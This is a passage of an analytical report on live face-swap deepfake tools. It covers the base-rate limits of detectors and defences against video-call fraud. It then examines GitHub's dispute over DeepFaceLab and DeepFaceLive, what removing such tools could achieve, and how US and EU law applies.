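Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose 1 call in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a detector catches 95% of fraudulent calls but also flags 1% of genuine ones. In a million calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 fraudulent calls and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine ones, so only about 1 in 106 alarms would be real.

The false alarm rate matters far more here than the catch rate. Even if the detector caught every fake, only 1 in 101 alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, it would have to flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 genuine calls. The system that Firc and colleagues tested flagged 1 in 9, so at the same level of fraud, only about 1 in 1,140 of its alarms would be real.

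An alarm is much more likely to be correct if the detector runs only on calls that already look risky. If 1 in 100 of those calls is fraudulent, nearly half of the example detector's alarms are correct. This supports Mirsky's idea of challenging only suspicious callers. An alarm should also lead to a further check, since automatic refusals would mostly affect honest people.

### Defences that don't judge the picture

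Detection may also get harder. In Fortune (2025), a researcher predicted that software will generate entire call participants in real time, copying a real person's behaviour as well as their looks. Several defences, though, would work the same way no matter how realistic the face became.

The first approach is to verify where the video comes from. An identity-checking app can test whether someone has tampered with the phone and accept pictures only from its built-in camera. This blocks many injection attacks but not presentation attacks, where the camera is genuine. The check is also weaker in a web browser, which relies on the computer's list of cameras. On an ordinary video call, the other participants usually can't check the source.

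Banks can also ask for independent testing. The usual international standard for testing liveness checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers presentation attacks but not video injected through a virtual camera, as Firc and colleagues point out. In 2024 the European standards body CEN published a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, that sets out how a laboratory should test a product's defences against injected video. A pass applies only to the version and the attacks that the laboratory tested, so a later update or a new tool may change the result. A pass also doesn't show whether the product can detect a face swap in a call between colleagues, or a real person who takes the check on a criminal's behalf.

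For calls between people who know each other, the simplest defence is to hang up and call back on a number on file. A call to the real chief financial officer would probably have stopped the Arup fraud. This defence only works if the number doesn't come from the suspicious message and the reply doesn't go through the same account, since the FaceStealer hackers had taken over their victims' messaging accounts. Criminals can also hijack phone numbers. Calling back doesn't help the target of a romance scam, who has only ever had the scammer's number.

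Companies can also require a second person to approve large payments. This works best if the second person wasn't on the call and checks the reason for the payment independently. If they approve it because a colleague says the boss asked, the same fake face has in effect fooled them both. The rule doesn't protect private individuals or payments below the approval limit, and it doesn't stop frauds that involve no payment, such as opening an account or persuading someone to install malicious software.

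## Did GitHub take DeepFaceLive down, and what would removal achieve?

There is no evidence that GitHub ever disabled DeepFaceLive. The closest recorded case is a 2024 dispute over DeepFaceLab, iperov's offline face-swapping program, which is also still on GitHub.

DeepFaceLive initially offered ready-made face models of celebrities, including Tom Cruise, but dropped them before GitHub had a policy on deepfake tools. iperov says the people in the later library "do not exists". Yet one model is named after Keanu Reeves, and another, listed as AVA_DE_ADDARIO on the releases page of iperov's *DeepFaceLive*, seems to play on the name of the actress Alexandra Daddario. An invented name does little to protect a real person if viewers recognise the face.

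### The 2024 dispute

In April 2024, GitHub proposed a rule in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*. It would ban projects built to use synthetic media for disinformation or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), including sexual deepfakes, and projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" such a use. The public could comment until 20 May.

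In GitHub's discussion *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, developers asked whether the rule would cover Stable Diffusion, a general image generator that users can train to depict a particular person. A GitHub employee said it would not. The employee said the company would look at a project's context and how its makers described its purpose, and would act against tools made or promoted for abuse.

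DeepFaceLab was harder to classify because it is a general face-swapping program whose front page linked to MrDeepFakes, then the largest public site for sexual deepfakes. iperov wrote in the discussion that GitHub would remove the repository in three days, even though it had no working direct links to intimate content. iperov argued that removals like this would drive developers underground and leave nothing to train deepfake detectors on, and threatened to give a new face-replacement method only to "VIP customers" instead of publishing it.

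GitHub replied that it did not want to remove research. It wanted projects to stop linking to sites that promote and distribute non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and it offered iperov more time. The support team then asked iperov to remove the links to MrDeepFakes. iperov objected that the links led only to the site's forum, and that GitHub could still remove the repository a year later under some new policy.

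The first objection is weak. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that 57% of the forum's threads were about tools for making deepfake videos, but members also commissioned sexual deepfakes there, and the researchers collected 830 paid requests. The worry about later policies is stronger, because "suggest in any way" is broad wording and GitHub gave its assurances about general tools in a blog post and in comments, not in the text of the rule.

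The rule also does not mention fraud, which is the main concern about DeepFaceLive. It would cover a program for impersonating people on video calls only if GitHub treated the impersonation as disinformation.

### Did GitHub remove DeepFaceLab?

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, had pressed GitHub for years to act. In a letter, NCOSE (2024) criticised the company for failing to ban "projects like DeepFaceLab". By 11 October 2024, NCOSE's *An Ecosystem of Exploitation* reported that GitHub had removed several repositories, including DeepFaceLab. The group repeated this in *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*.

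Dated records of DeepFaceLab and DeepFaceLive allow a partial check. They come from the project pages, a saved copy of iperov's GitHub profile, and Ecosyste.ms index entries for both projects.

| Date | DeepFaceLab | DeepFaceLive |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2023 | | Archived |
| May 2024 | Online, archived | Online, archived |
| 12 July 2024 | Online, 46,283 stars | |
| 29 September 2024 | | Online, 26,209 stars |
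| By 11 October 2024 | Removed, according to NCOSE | |
| 8 November 2024 | | Last change |
| 13 November 2024 | Archived (date now shown) | |
| April 2026 | | Online, archived |

iperov had therefore archived both projects before the dispute came to a head, and the three-day deadline did not lead to any lasting removal, since DeepFaceLab was online in July. The later archive date probably has a simple explanation. Nobody can edit an archived repository, so to take out a link iperov had to reopen it, change the page and archive it again, after which GitHub would show the new date. The current *DeepFaceLab* page has no link to MrDeepFakes. DeepFaceLive had also linked to the site, and its last change, five days earlier, may have been part of the same clean-up.

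It is unclear what happened to DeepFaceLab between 12 July and 13 November. GitHub may have disabled it for a while, in which case NCOSE's statement was true when made. A possible clue is the number of stars, which users give a project to bookmark or recommend it. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) puts DeepFaceLab's total at 17,200, far below the July 2024 figure. GitHub erases a repository's stars when the owner makes it private, so a period out of public view could explain a drop. But a count that restarted at zero is unlikely to have reached 17,200 in about five months, and the paper may have used an old figure.

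Any removal was temporary. The Ars Technica article *Largest deepfake porn site shuts down forever* reported in May 2025 that anyone could still copy the repository. DeepFaceLive's GitHub star count rose to about 27,400 by January 2025, with no sign of a drop.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

NCOSE also states that DeepFaceLab's code produced 95% of all deepfakes, but gives no source. The Ars Technica article attributes the estimate to researchers. The figure most likely began as advertising by iperov, the program's developer. An earlier version of DeepFaceLab's front page claimed that the program produced more than 95% of deepfake videos, with no count or method to support it.

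The claim may have been roughly right for face-swapped videos around 2020, when DeepFaceLab had few serious rivals. It can't be right for all deepfakes now, because they include pictures from image generators and "nudify" apps, which produce fake nudes from ordinary photos.

A second claim is more damaging and has even less evidence to support it. Ding and Suresh write that DeepFaceLab's creators built MrDeepFakes, and the Ars Technica article credits the site's owner with creating DeepFaceLab. According to 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, the German magazine Der Spiegel identified the person behind the site as a 36-year-old hospital worker in Toronto. No known evidence connects that person to iperov. DeepFaceLab's page sent users to the site, but that doesn't show that the two had the same owner.

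### The case for restriction

Those links still mattered, since NCOSE lists GitHub among the ten largest sources of visitors to MrDeepFakes. In November 2023 the site held about 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of some 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. Han and colleagues found that creators struggled most with collecting pictures of the target's face, learning the software and getting access to powerful hardware. GitHub supplied free software, and DeepFaceLab's front page pointed to a community that could help with those difficulties.

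Supporters of removal can argue that it may deter some of the many people who act on impulse, even if it wouldn't stop someone skilled and determined. An extra hour of searching, or a dead link where the instructions used to be, may be enough to put them off. The victims may also be people with no public profile. Of 1,942 people whom Han and colleagues looked up, 271 fell far short of the site's own definition of a celebrity.

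Ding and Suresh argue that to prevent the harm of sexual deepfakes, governments and companies have to deal with the software used to make them, including face-swapping programs and nearly 200 nudify services. Labelling a deepfake as fake doesn't undo the harm to the victim, since viewers often know already. Takedown procedures begin after publication and leave the victim to find and report each copy.

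They also describe this technology as malicious in itself and built for a single purpose. That description fits DeepNude, a nudify program that worked only on pictures of women, much better than it fits DeepFaceLab. According to Vice, the makers of an advertisement for the Belgian Football Association and of several viral entertainment videos used DeepFaceLab. The description fits DeepFaceLive even less well, since people use it mainly to appear on camera as someone else.

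### The case for hosting

GitHub bases its approach to deepfake tools on its malware policy. It lets security researchers publish code that exploits a weakness, because others can study the code and build defences, but it removes projects that people are using in active attacks. It similarly distinguishes general deepfake tools from those designed for abuse.

Detection research partly supports this argument. Xie and Luo trained their vibration test entirely on fakes from DeepFaceLive, and the security company ID R&D also tried its detector on the program, according to Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub*. But iperov overstated the point, because if GitHub removed the code, researchers could get it from the same copies as everyone else. Researchers would lose more if developers stopped publishing new methods, as iperov threatened to do.

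GitHub distinguishes general tools from abusive ones partly by how their makers describe them, so a developer can comply by editing a project's front page without changing the program. DeepFaceLab lost its link, but people who already had the software could still use it as before.

Even so, the link may have been the right target. Widder and colleagues (2022) interviewed people involved in an open-source deepfake project that disapproves of sexual uses. The licence allowed anyone to use the code for any purpose, and the interviewees tended to believe that the technology would spread whatever they did. According to Han and colleagues' summary of the study, the interviewees saw refusing technical help to people making sexual deepfakes as their best means of control. DeepFaceLab's front page instead sent people who needed help to a forum that specialised in giving it.

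### What removal could change

DeepFaceLive had 4,465 forks, or copies under other users' accounts, in September 2024. If an owner deletes a public repository, its forks survive. GitHub could disable those too, but not the copies on people's computers or on other sites. DeepFaceLab's page, for example, offers the finished Windows program through a torrent and two file-sharing services, so GitHub does not host the version most users would want.

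Removing a project usually stops its development, but DeepFaceLive has had no new features since 2023, so there is little left to stop. Archiving has not ended interest in it. Its stars rose from about 27,400 in January 2025 to 30,700 in April 2026, or around 220 a month. Stars don't show how many people use the tool, but the increase suggests that newcomers still find the page. Removal would take down that official page and the ready-made face models in its releases, until someone posted copies elsewhere.

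Many of those newcomers could choose Deep-Live-Cam, a free live face-swap program by another developer that needs only one photo of the face the user wants to show. It briefly topped GitHub's list of trending projects in August 2024. According to Ecosyste.ms, it had 39,728 stars that November and 98,186 two years later, when its developers were still updating it. It gained about 2,400 stars a month, roughly eleven times DeepFaceLive's rate.

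Marginal risk is the harm that a tool adds beyond what people could already do with its substitutes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people would each use DeepFaceLive to impersonate someone. If GitHub removed it, 70 might switch to Deep-Live-Cam, 25 might find a copy elsewhere and 5 might give up. Removal would then prevent 5 impersonations, even though the program would have been used in all 100.

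Deep-Live-Cam is more useful than DeepFaceLive for impersonating a private person with few pictures online. DeepFaceLive should give a closer likeness, but only of someone with thousands of pictures to train on. The risk it adds beyond that of its substitutes is therefore probably greatest for people with many hours of public footage, such as celebrities and senior executives.

Critics can fairly object that this reasoning excuses every tool. Leaving Deep-Live-Cam up looks harmless because DeepFaceLive exists, and vice versa. If GitHub removed all live face-swap programs, more than 5 of the 100 might give up. But that would ban a whole kind of software, including for streamers and researchers, and GitHub has said it does not want such a ban.

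Sexual deepfakes have even more substitutes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found 810 Stable Diffusion versions aimed at identifiable people, or 7.3% of those it examined on Civitai and Hugging Face. Moon reported in July 2026 that researchers had found most of the models they investigated on Hugging Face would produce sexual deepfakes (*Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*).

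### What happened after earlier crackdowns

GitHub banned copies of DeepNude in 2019, but they kept spreading elsewhere, according to The Daily Dot's *GitHub bans DeepNude apps*. NCOSE's searches of GitHub for "deepnude" still found 54 repositories in May 2023 and 68 in February 2024, though these were not necessarily working copies.

Google tried to restrict access to computing power instead. It barred deepfake training from the free version of Colab, its service for running code on Google's computers (The Decoder, *Google bans deepfake training in Colab*). Han and colleagues still list free Colab access among the resources MrDeepFakes members relied on, although some of the guides the researchers read may predate the ban.

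The biggest test of removal came in May 2025, when MrDeepFakes closed after a service provider cut it off. Days earlier, Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against nonconsensual intimate imagery. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined what followed on three other sites. They used each site's other pornography sections to estimate how many posts its deepfake section would have had without these events. One site's deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than expected, and a request board on the forum 4chan received about 3,300 more.

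The closure may not have caused the growth, because the rise on the first site began in March, before either event, and better image generators could have increased deepfake posts in the same months. Given these numbers, though, it is hard to argue that the crackdown reduced activity overall. Henry Ajder, a deepfake researcher, still welcomed the closure in an interview with CBS News (2025) because he expected the scattered users to end up somewhere smaller and less prominent.

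Removing DeepFaceLive would probably achieve less than closing MrDeepFakes did, because a copy of the program works as well as the original from the first day, while a replacement website has to attract videos and members again.

### Does the law reach the tool?

American law mostly deals with what people do with face-swap software. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-made forgeries, punishable by up to two years in prison. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The act does not make it an offence to write or host a face-swap program. Someone who uses DeepFaceLive to trick a victim out of money commits fraud, as they would if they used a forged letter.

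Two enforcement actions in 2026 likewise targeted sites that distributed deepfakes, not the developers of general face-swapping software. In June federal authorities used the Act to seize the domain names of two sites, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). In September the Manhattan district attorney seized the domain names of twelve more, which hosted videos of over 1,200 people, as Greig (2026) reported in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*.

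European Union law now covers some tools as well as their misuse. Its ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). DeepFaceLive doesn't undress anyone, and the ban's drafters probably didn't have it in mind. Face-swapping software that people also use to make sexual videos, such as DeepFaceLab, may be a harder case for regulators.
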